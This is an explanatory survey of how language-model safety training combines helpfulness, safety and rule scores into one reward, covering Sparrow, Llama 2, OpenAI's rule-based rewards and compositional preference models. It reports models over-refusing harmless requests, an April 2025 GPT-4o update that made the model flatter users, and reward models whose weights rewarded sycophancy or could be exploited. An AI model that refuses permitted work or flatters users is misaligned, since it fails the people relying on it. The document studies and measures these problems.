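# Safety rewards built from many rule and attribute scores with fitted weights

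## How several safety scores become one reward

Safety training teaches a language model which requests to answer, which to decline, and how to do so. Much of this training uses a reward, a number assigned to each response the model produces during training, to make high-reward responses more common. Developers often combine several scores into this reward. One score might measure how helpful a response is, while others might indicate whether a refusal sounds judgmental or whether the text contains disallowed content. Developers usually multiply each score by a weight and add the results.

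The weights matter most when the scores disagree. A person, or a language model asked to judge importance, chooses a *hand-set weight* without fitting it to data. An optimizer computes a *fitted weight* from data before training starts. The training run can also adjust the weights as it goes. The scores come in two kinds. A *rule score* measures how fully a response satisfies one written rule, and it usually comes from a *grader*, a language model that reads the response and returns the score. An *attribute score* rates one general quality, such as helpfulness, honesty or safety.

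### Learning from a reward

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these choices. In the last stage, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because otherwise it can start producing text that reads badly despite scoring well.

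Two algorithms are common in that last stage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward, makes choices that beat the prediction more likely, and limits how much a single update can gain by changing those probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use that second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

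The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. What ties that number to human verdicts is the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

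The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A score of zero from an ordinary reward model therefore has no meaning of its own, and two reward models trained on different comparisons can have quite different ranges. This is harmless with only one reward model, but becomes a nuisance when someone wants to add the outputs of several.

### Why one score is not enough

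Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) observe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that a model that replies "I can't answer that" to everything is perfectly harmless but not very useful. Training that rewards only harmlessness can produce such a model, while training that rewards only helpfulness favors a clear, complete answer to a dangerous question. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) illustrate the conflict in *Safe RLHF* with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough, well-organized reply wins on helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks wins on harmlessness. If annotators had to pick one overall winner, nobody could tell from their choice how they had weighed the two, so Dai and colleagues asked for separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

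Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032), so a single scale from cautious to permissive does not describe these models well. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the benign ones and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B over-refused only 0.26% of the time but complied harmfully 29.7% of the time, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates under 1%.

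That correlation compares finished models from many developers, some of whom trained for safety much better than others, and a badly trained model can fail in both directions at once. It doesn't show whether improving on one goal within a single training run worsens the other. An earlier benchmark, OR-Bench, did find that safer models over-refused more, across 32 models. The audit does establish that neither rate can substitute for the other.

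Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *RefusalBench*, using 141 protein-design prompts written in matched sets that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 frontier models. Grok 4.20 best separated the dangerous targets from the benign ones but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

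The newest models over-refuse far less on their developers' own tests, but both over-refusal and the handling of risky requests still need to be measured. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no refusals of benign test requests through its programming interface and a 0.34% refusal rate in its consumer app. On requests about disordered eating, the model refused no benign requests through the programming interface, but it answered risky ones harmlessly 95.7% of the time, down from 97.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. An over-refusal test alone would not have shown this decline. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

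### The weighted sum

Reinforcement learning needs a single number per response, so the scores have to meet somewhere. The simplest meeting place is the weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the i-th score and wᵢ its weight. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One response explains everything, down to quantities, and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Another names the combinations to avoid and leaves out the detail, for 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the detailed response wins by 0.83 to 0.54. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 the cautious one wins, by 0.82 to 0.34. Neither response changed, and neither did any score, but training would push the model in opposite directions.

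The cautious response scores 0.4 lower on helpfulness and 0.7 higher on safety. If the two weights add up to one, it ranks higher once the safety weight passes 4/11, or about 0.36. The weights determine how much helpfulness a given gain in safety is worth. Choosing a safety weight of 0.3 rather than 0.4 may seem like a small adjustment, but it reverses the ranking of this pair. The same adjustment would not change the ranking of most pairs, because one response is better on both scores or because the trade-off is far from break-even.

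A weight's effect also depends on the range of the score it multiplies. If helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.2 counts for ten times as much. The overall size of the weights can matter as well. Under PPO, doubling all of them makes the reward larger relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under GRPO, the doubling cancels out because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. A score that is the same for every response in the group also has no influence on that update, whatever its weight.

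### Sparrow and Llama 2

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (Glaese et al., 2022) is an early example of a system trained with a reward that includes many rule scores. The researchers wrote 23 rules, ranging from "Do not make statements which are threatening" to a ban on needless repetition. Paid raters held conversations in which they tried to make the agent break one rule, and judged afterwards whether it had. The researchers trained a single rule model on 14,576 such conversations, along with ratings of ordinary ones. It takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and returns the probability that the agent complied, so one model can produce all 23 scores. A separate reward model, trained on people's choices between responses, supplied a general preference score.

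For reinforcement learning they combined these as

R = preference score + (1/n) Σ rule scoreᵢ − penalties for length and bad formatting,

after rescaling the preference and rule scores by their running means and standard deviations, because the two models had different output ranges. (The learning algorithm was advantage actor-critic, an older relative of PPO.) Every rule therefore has a weight of 1/n, or about 0.043 with 23 rules, and no optimizer fitted any of it. A plain average can look like the absence of a decision, but it is a fairly strong one. On the rescaled scores, threatening someone counts exactly as much as repeating oneself, and a twenty-fourth rule would dilute all the others.

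Sparrow also used the scores to choose among eight candidate replies before showing one to the user. For this step, Glaese and colleagues multiplied instead of adding, taking the geometric mean of the rule probabilities and multiplying it by a rescaled preference score. Multiplying penalizes a single clear violation more than adding does. If a reply is certain to satisfy 22 rules and has a 1% chance of satisfying the last, the average of the probabilities is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82.

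The results support having separate scores. Training on the preference score alone made responses much more popular with raters but also raised the rate of rule violations, and adding the rule scores brought violations down. The full system broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. However, it did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that those rules had too little training data, that raters who didn't know the rules had rewarded answers that broke them, and that search results had given bad answers some support. Better weights might not have fixed any of these problems, because giving a score more weight does not make it more accurate.

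For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta instead trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a single reward model has difficulty handling both goals because it has to recognize adversarial prompts as well as pick the better response. On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with human verdicts 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety comparisons, where the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. These figures compare the two specialized models with each other, not with a single model trained for both goals, so they are at best indirect evidence that two models work better than one.

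Llama 2's reward switched between a safety score and a helpfulness score, though people sometimes describe it as a weighted combination. The safety score was the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score was the reward. Meta's researchers then rescaled the result to keep it in balance with the drift penalty.

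Suppose Meta's models had given the two replies about cleaning products the same scores as before. Both safety scores, 0.2 and 0.9, clear the cut-off, so on an untagged prompt only helpfulness counts, and the detailed reply wins by 0.9 to 0.5. On a tagged prompt the safety score is used instead, and the cautious reply wins by 0.9 to 0.2. The person or program that tags the prompts therefore determines much of the balance between safety and helpfulness, which weights set in other systems. Meta also chose the cut-off by hand. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. An unsafe response that it missed on an untagged prompt was rewarded for helpfulness alone.

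More recently, for GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a response with a severe violation gets zero reward however useful it is. The cautious reply about cleaning products would score higher, 0.45 to 0.18. This formula has no weights to choose, but somebody still has to decide how much a borderline violation lowers the safety score.

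### Where the weights could come from

Most work on the weighted sum takes one of four positions on who or what should set the weights.

- **A written policy.** OpenAI's rule-based rewards start from a behavior policy, the written statement of how the model should respond to each kind of request. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fit the weights so that the total reward ranks sample responses in the order the policy implies. They distrust human comparisons here because annotators with vague instructions fall back on their own biases.
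- **Human preferences.** Other researchers fit the weights to those same comparisons, on the view that people's choices reveal how much each quality matters to them. Some use a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and outputs the weights for it, so that safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in one about poetry.
- **A limit on harm.** Dai and colleagues have the designers choose a threshold, the highest average harm score that training is meant to allow. The weight on harm, which they call the multiplier, rises while the model is over the threshold and falls while it is under. Their objection to a fixed ratio is that it risks overemphasizing one goal at the other's expense.
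- **The designers, once.** Weights can also stay where a person put them, as Sparrow's equal shares did. Fixed weights are easy to inspect and cannot absorb the errors of a dataset. The case for them depends on how much worse a model turns out when its weights are only roughly right.

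## OpenAI's rule-based rewards, with weights fitted to a written policy

People who write a behavior policy can usually say which of two responses is better. If a user wants help planning a burglary, a short refusal is better than a refusal with a lecture, and either is better than a burglary plan. But hardly anyone could say whether "contains a lecture" should have a weight of −0.4 or −4. This is the argument for having designers supply the rankings and an optimizer fit the weights to them. Mu and colleagues presented OpenAI's version of this method, rule-based rewards, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

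The usual alternative is a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two problems with this in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*. A team can spend so long working out the details of a policy with its annotators that the policy has changed by the time they finish. The team also has to make its instructions more and more specific to keep out the annotators' own biases, until "you're left with the same rules we give to a model." Once those rules exist, having annotators apply them is slow and noisy.

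Mu and colleagues give an example of the noise. Some annotators who ranked responses to messages about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A reward model trained on those rankings would also give higher scores to responses with the number, and fixing that would require relabeling the data.

More recent work at OpenAI suggests that the problem goes beyond occasional mistakes. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model to write lists of grading criteria that would let a grader reproduce a reward model's outputs. For a reward model trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the criteria that worked best favored confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and concrete output even when it contained minor inaccuracies. For a reward model trained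 on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, the criteria were quite different. They put more emphasis on accuracy and favored short refusals. The two groups had also seen different prompts and responses, so the difference isn't entirely due to who made the choices. It is still some evidence that ordinary preferences are a poor substitute for a policy, and that annotators who know the policy can do better. Mu and colleagues therefore needed to beat trained annotators, and they chose a baseline of that kind.

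### From a policy to scores

OpenAI used an early form of the method for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a GPT-4 classifier used a rubric to sort each response into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. The team computed weights for this signal that would "overcome undesired preferences" of the ordinary reward model, and rewrote some of the reward model's training data that conflicted with the signal. The report gives no formula for the weights. It reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety measures.

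In their 2024 paper, Mu and colleagues start with a content policy that defines which requests count as unsafe and a behavior policy that assigns each kind of request one of three response types. A *hard refusal*, used for requests such as writing malware, contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal* is for people who may be in distress. It acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but declines to describe methods of self-harm. *Comply* means answering as helpfully as possible. It covers ordinary requests and ones that merely sound dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text or summarizing the history of a slur. For their experiments, the researchers wrote a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. They say it does not reflect OpenAI's real policies.

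They then broke the policy down into 21 yes/no statements about a response, which they call propositions. "Contains a short apology" is one, and "uses language that is threatening" is another. In their experience, language models are better at answering narrow questions like these than at rating a response against a whole policy. How a statement counts depends on the response type:

| The response... | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
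|---|---|---|---|
| says the model can't comply | required | desired | own weight only |
| encourages professional help | undesired | required | own weight only |
| judges the user | unacceptable | unacceptable | own weight only |
| refers to a safety policy | undesired | undesired | undesired |
| answers the request fully | unacceptable | not used | desired |
| contains disallowed content | disallowed | disallowed | disallowed |

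(Where the table has "own weight only", the statement's score enters the reward but does not help define any of the classes described below.)

The grader answers each question with "yes" or "no", and the rule score is the probability it assigns to "yes". A borderline judgmental response might score 0.6 for being judgmental, rather than 0 or 1. The researchers used a model with no safety training as the grader because it was more precise at spotting disallowed content. They wrote the grader's prompts by hand and tuned them against 518 responses they had labeled themselves. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time on these responses, which are the only human-labeled safety data the method uses.

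The scores for individual statements can't capture everything in the policy, because some of it concerns combinations. An apology is a good thing in a refusal and worth nothing in front of a bomb recipe. A weighted sum of separate scores gives the apology the same credit in both. Mu and colleagues deal with this by adding five more scores, one for each class of response:

1. ideal, with all the desired traits and nothing disallowed;
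2. minimum acceptable style, which is the right behavior with some flaws of style;
3. unacceptable, which is the wrong behavior but still logical and free of disallowed content;
4. illogical, which does not follow from the conversation;
5. disallowed, with disallowed content somewhere in the response.

The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of the statements that define it, rescaled so that the five classes add up to one. If the grader gives 0.9 to "contains an apology" and 0.8 to "adds nothing beyond a brief refusal", together they contribute a factor of 0.72 to the product for "ideal". A class therefore scores high only if every statement in its definition holds.

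The paper calls each number that enters the sum a *feature*. Hard refusals have 20 features (15 statement scores and five class scores), soft refusals have 23, and comply has 18. That makes about sixty weights to fit, far fewer than the parameters in a reward model.

### Ranked examples without annotators

Fitting the weights requires example responses ranked in the correct order. Mu and colleagues generated these instead of collecting them, with four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts. If the prompt calls for a hard refusal, the four are an ideal refusal, two bad refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as being judgmental or changing the subject), and one response with the disallowed content. A model trained only to be helpful writes each response to have specified traits. A moderation model, the grader, and some quality filters then check for those traits, and the model tries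 again if any are missing.

The policy's rules determine the ranking, with the ideal response first, bad refusals next and disallowed content last, so nobody has to compare the responses. This also makes the method easy to update. If the policy changes so that refusals should no longer include an apology, the designers change the rule, generate new examples and fit the weights again.

The method depends on knowing which response type a prompt calls for, and software decided that as well. People agreed with the automatic label for 96% of the prompts labeled soft refusal, 90% of those labeled hard refusal and 85% of those labeled comply. Some of the disagreements are probably close calls, but where the label is wrong, the ranking is reversed and the method penalizes the right answer.

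### Fitting the weights

For a prompt p and a response c, the total reward is

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c),

where R_rm is the score from an existing reward model, the φᵢ are the features, and the wᵢ are the weights. The existing reward model learned from comparisons that rated helpfulness alone, on prompts without unsafe requests. Its score has no adjustable weight in front of it. Only the wᵢ can change.

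The fit looks at every pair of responses to the same prompt in which one ranks above the other, and minimizes a *hinge loss*:

L(w) = average over pairs of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

If the better response is ahead by at least one point, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If it is ahead by 0.4, the pair adds 0.6, and if it is behind by 0.5, the pair adds 1.5. The required lead of one point is called the *margin*. Without it, a pair with a lead of 0.001 would add nothing to the loss, though such a small difference would have almost no effect on training.

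A small example shows how this works. Take a prompt that the model should refuse, with three possible responses and only three features, each simply 0 or 1: refuses, judgmental and disallowed. The helpful-only reward model scores the clean refusal 0.2, the judgmental refusal 0.5 and the harmful answer 1.5, which is the reverse of the order that the policy requires. With all the weights at zero, the three pairs have losses of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.0. Now set the weights to +1 for refuses, −1.3 for judgmental and −2.3 for disallowed:

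| Response | Reward model | Rules add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.2 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | +1 − 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmful answer | 1.5 | −2.3 | −0.8 |

Each response is now exactly one point ahead of the next, so every margin is met and the loss is zero.

The −1.3 penalty comes from the reward model's scores. The two refusals differ only in tone, and the reward model scores the judgmental one 0.3 higher, so the penalty has to cancel that 0.3 and add the required margin of 1. A reward model that already scored judgmental refusals lower would need a smaller penalty. If it gave the three responses 1.5, 0.4 and −0.8, the margins would hold with every weight at zero. The weights therefore measure how far this particular reward model is from the policy, not how bad it is to be judgmental.

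Other weights, such as +1.65, −1.3 and −1.65, meet the margins in the example just as well. Mu and colleagues narrowed the choice with *weight decay*, which pulls all the weights toward zero, using the strongest pull that did not increase errors on test data. The loss also stops falling once the margins are met, and together these keep the rules from outweighing the reward model. In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a post that accompanied the research, OpenAI says it intended the rules to affect the total no more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide things like writing style. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

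The weights correct one particular reward model, so they can fail when that model is replaced. Suppose a retrained version keeps the same ranking but doubles the scores to 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0. With the old weights, the totals are 1.4, 0.7 and 0.7, so the harmful answer now ties with the judgmental refusal. The weights have to be fitted again even though the rules and the policy haven't changed, but this takes little compute.

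A version of this problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Refitting all the weights after such a change is sensible, but it would have helped here only if the ranked examples had included flattering responses ranked low. OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery at the time, so the examples probably would not have included such responses.

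The policy also ranks the responses without saying how far apart they are, so the fit has to set the distances. The loss uses the same one-point margin everywhere. In the example, a model that gave the clean refusal half the time and the harmful answer the other half would earn 0.2 on average, the same as a model that always gave the judgmental refusal, though few designers would call the two equally good. This hardly matters for requests where the model can learn to give the clean refusal every time. On ambiguous requests, where it will sometimes guess wrong, the distances determine which kind of error it favors. Designers could demand a larger margin for disallowed content, but they would then be choosing a number by hand again.

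Before a training run, the designers can check the fitted reward on held-out ranked examples. The helpful-only reward model barely distinguished ideal refusals from bad refusals or from disallowed content. With the rules added and the largest grader, a worse response outscored the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for comply prompts. If errors are too common, the designers can add features or try something other than a weighted sum.

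### How the trained models compared

Mu and colleagues used PPO to train three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human safety data, in which annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers corrected this data before using it because an earlier version had produced a model that refused every safe test prompt. The third used the helpful-only reward model plus the fitted rules, and the grader scored its responses to safety-related prompts during training.

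For the human evaluation, members of the research team judged responses to 283 prompts that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each response. The researchers also ran automatic tests on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on 198 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

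| | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: not unsafe | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Human evaluation: no over-refusal | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Human evaluation: F1 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| WildChat: not unsafe (rule-based grader) | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| WildChat: not unsafe (Llama Guard 2) | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| XSTest: no over-refusal | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

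The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two rates above it, so it falls sharply if either is low. The rule-based model has the highest F1 score, and it leads the human-data model by 5.4 points, well beyond the statistical noise. It leads the helpful-only model by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so that difference could be chance. The WildChat results are much stronger evidence that the rules improved on helpful-only training, because the share of responses without unsafe content rose from 69.3% to 96.0%.

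Human data still produced the safest model on all of these tests, but the rules improved the balance between safety and over-refusal. For instance, the human-data model refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball, while the rule-based model answered. The human-data model refused few of the XSTest questions, which suggests that most of its over-refusals in the human evaluation came from real users' messages that a moderation filter had flagged but the evaluators considered fine.

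Whether this balance is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The rule-based model does 2.7 points worse than the human-data model on safety and 12.3 points better on over-refusal. The F1 score gives a point of either about the same weight. On these figures, the human-data model is the better choice for someone who thinks a point of unsafe output is more than four and a half times as bad as a point of over-refusal. The optimizer found the weights, but somebody still has to choose that ratio to judge which model is better. The rule-based model is probably the better choice for a general chatbot asked about baseball, but it might not be for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon.

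The researchers' internal tests also share parts with the training, since they use the same yes/no statements and the same kind of grader that supplied the reward. If the grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the model can learn to produce it and the test will miss it too. Mu and colleagues point this out. They tested on different prompts and turned the grader's probabilities into yes/no verdicts without fitted weights, but neither step removes a blind spot in the grader. The human evaluation is a better safeguard, and so is Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that had no role in the training. Llama Guard 2 puts the three models in the same order on WildChat, but the rule-based model's improvement over the helpful-only one shrinks from 27 points to 10. The size of the improvement therefore depends a lot on the grader, though this doesn't mean the rule-based grader was wrong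 about the other 17 points, since it was checking responses against OpenAI's policy and Llama Guard 2 was not.

### Adding rules to an overcautious reward model

The main comparison has another weakness as evidence about the weights, because the models differed in their fine-tuning data as well as their reward. Before reinforcement learning, the rule-based model was fine-tuned on ideal responses from the synthetic data, while the human-data model was fine-tuned on ideal responses that annotators chose or wrote. Some of the difference in results could come from this fine-tuning.

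Two smaller experiments avoid the problem because they keep the initial fine-tuning data the same and only add the rules to the reward. The first started with the reward model trained on human safety data, which led to a lot of over-refusal. Adding rule-based rewards cut over-refusals by 16%. The second started with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which also encouraged refusals. Adding the rules cut over-refusals by 10% and made the model safer. These runs used a much smaller model, but they are probably the cleanest evidence in the paper for the central claim. They show that the method can correct a reward model that errs toward caution as well as one that errs toward harm. A company with years of old preference data could therefore correct its old reward model instead of throwing the data away.

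To match the amount of human labeling, the researchers also trained a model on only 518 responses from the human safety data, the same number they had labeled for tuning the grader. It did slightly worse than the rule-based model on both safety and over-refusal. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets. They also tested a few hand-set weights in place of the fitted ones, which mostly increased over-refusal but sometimes improved safety.

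### What OpenAI has done with the method since

OpenAI wrote in its post that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in future models. Weng told VentureBeat that the method had changed a great deal since the GPT-4 work. The published experiments, which used a simplified policy, therefore show how the fitting works but not which rules or weights OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

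In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described rule-based rewards as the method OpenAI developed for GPT-4 to trade off helpfulness and safety. They presented the safe-completion training used for GPT-5, which multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, as the next step. Between the two, OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to think through the text of the safety policy before answering.

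Yuan and colleagues' main reason for the change concerns the policy more than the weights. OpenAI's earlier rules on illicit behavior treated a request as either fine or not, based on how the user had phrased it. Yuan and colleagues think this was appropriate for early models like the first GPT-4, but it works badly for requests that could be innocent or dangerous. o3 gave a full answer when someone asked for the exact circuit needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, but refused outright when the same question was worded more bluntly. OpenAI had not trained o3 with the reward of Mu and colleagues, but that reward's three response types would have the same problem. None of them fits an answer that explains the general principles of firing circuits but leaves out the numbers. If the ranked examples contain no such answer, no choice of weights will favor it, and fitting will reproduce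 the ranking even if its designers later decide it was too crude.

### When the policy doesn't settle the ranking

Mu and colleagues could generate rankings automatically because their policy was specific. They contrast this with Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a language model compares responses using general principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful." Such a principle leaves the definition of harm to the model.

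Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights to a more general kind of document, the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 grading criteria and used the 89 that made a difference in their experiments. They then had each of three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) score a set of responses on the criteria and rank the same responses with guidance from the constitution. The fitted weights are those that best predict the ranking from the scores. This setup has no separate reward model for the weights to correct, so they give some indication of how much each quality matters, at least according to the model that did the ranking.

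The fitted weights also pick up that model's biases. They rewarded sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, although this goes against the constitution. Because each criterion had its own visible weight, Gaebler and colleagues could find the problem and replace the reward with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward were much less swayed by users' stated opinions, even on topics outside the training data. As the researchers gradually raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became both more helpful and more harmful. They say the method does not determine what a model's priorities should be, and they treat the fitted weights as a starting point for people to adjust.

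A written document can determine how responses are ranked only to the extent that it is specific. The rules of Mu and colleagues leave almost nothing to interpretation, but people had to write all of them. A constitution covers far more situations with less work, but a language model has to settle the cases it leaves open. For most of what a chatbot does, it may not be possible to write rules as complete as those for hard refusals.

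Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules work well where the desired behavior breaks down into statements that are easy to check, and are harder to apply to tasks like writing a good essay. They suggest combining rules with a reward model trained on human preferences, so that rules can forbid slang in the essay while the reward model scores its coherence. They already relied on this division for safe requests, where the rules mainly penalized refusals and the reward model supplied most of the judgment about quality. Training with this combination doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general abilities. The rule-based model scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 75.9% for the helpful-only model, and the two were within a point of each other on three other benchmarks.

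Nobody in that study trained a model to write essays, however. The combination also brings back the human preferences that the rules were supposed to replace, and the rules correct only the faults that someone thought to write down. If users like confident guesses, as the ordinary users studied by Sodhi and colleagues seemed to, the total reward will keep favoring such guesses until a designer notices and adds a rule against them.

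## Reward models with weights fitted to human preferences

The main argument for fitting weights to human preferences is that people can easily compare responses that few behavior policies are detailed enough to rank, such as two essays or two explanations of a tax form. With enough of these choices, an optimizer can estimate how much weight people give each attribute, even if they couldn't state the weights themselves. For example, someone who keeps picking accurate answers over friendlier ones evidently cares more about accuracy. Some researchers add that the right balance depends on the request, so the weights should change with the prompt.

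An ordinary reward model is trained on the same kind of human preferences and also takes the prompt as input, but its designers can't easily see which qualities it rewards. With a weighted sum, they choose which qualities can affect the reward and can look up the weight of each.

### One set of weights for every prompt

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, tried the simpler version, with the same weights for all prompts. They chose 13 qualities, such as factuality, readability and sufficient detail, and had a grader score each response from 1 to 10 on each. Response length was a fourteenth score. They rescaled every score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the size of a weight would not depend on the range of its score.

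To fit the weights, they took pairs of responses that people had compared, subtracted one response's scores from the other's, and ran a logistic regression on the differences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ wᵢ (sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the reward model's output. The regression penalizes large weights and adjusts only 14 numbers, whereas training an ordinary reward model would adjust billions. Go and colleagues drew the comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, a collection of replies to Reddit posts, using 20,000 examples from each. All the examples were about helpfulness, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety.

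They fitted the weights once with GPT-3.5 as the grader and once with Flan-T5, a much smaller model. These are some of the weights for HH-RLHF:

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 as grader | Flan-T5 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Both columns come from the same human choices. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent, with a few exceptions, and detail and factuality get similar weights from both graders. But the exceptions are large, with helpfulness falling from first place to ninth and readability from fourth to last. One likely reason is that most of the attribute scores rise and fall together, so the optimizer can move weight from one to another without changing its predictions much. The weights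 show how best to combine one grader's scores, but they are a much poorer guide to how much people value readability.

The fit is also stable across different samples of the training data. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of model on separate halves of the data, used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and compared the two copies' scores for that response. As the number of candidates grew, the scores diverged for ordinary reward models but stayed close for compositional ones. About 500 training examples were enough for this stability. The compositional model has only 14 weights, so it can't easily fit the quirks of particular annotators.

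This should also make the compositional model harder to exploit. To test this, the researchers used an established reward model as a proxy for people's true preferences and trained new models on preferences derived from its scores. They checked whether responses that scored higher under a new model also scored higher under the established one. The rank correlation was 0.93 on both datasets for the compositional model with Flan-T5. For an ordinary reward model of the same size, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP.

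Claude 2 also compared the response each model chose as the best of 16 with a random one from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's choice won 74.2% of the time with Flan-T5 as the grader and 81.0% with GPT-3.5, though the GPT-3.5 figure comes from a single run. The ordinary reward model's choice won 58.8% of the time. On SHP, the compositional model with Flan-T5 was ahead by less than two points, well within the noise.

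A further test suggests that the fitted weights contributed little to the improvement over the ordinary reward model. Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone won 70.7% on HH-RLHF, and the other 13 scores and the fitted weights added 3.5 points, about one standard error. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking a language model for a score. The ordinary model may also have had too little data, since a reward model trained on much larger datasets won 82.9%.

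*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) repeated the method with GPT-4 as the grader. The 14 attributes predicted people's choices correctly 68.9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP. A list of 50 attributes that language models generated without human help did about as well, at 68.1% and 67.9%. With either list, the weighted sum got about a third of the choices wrong. Some of those are probably choices people would disagree on, which no set of weights could predict.

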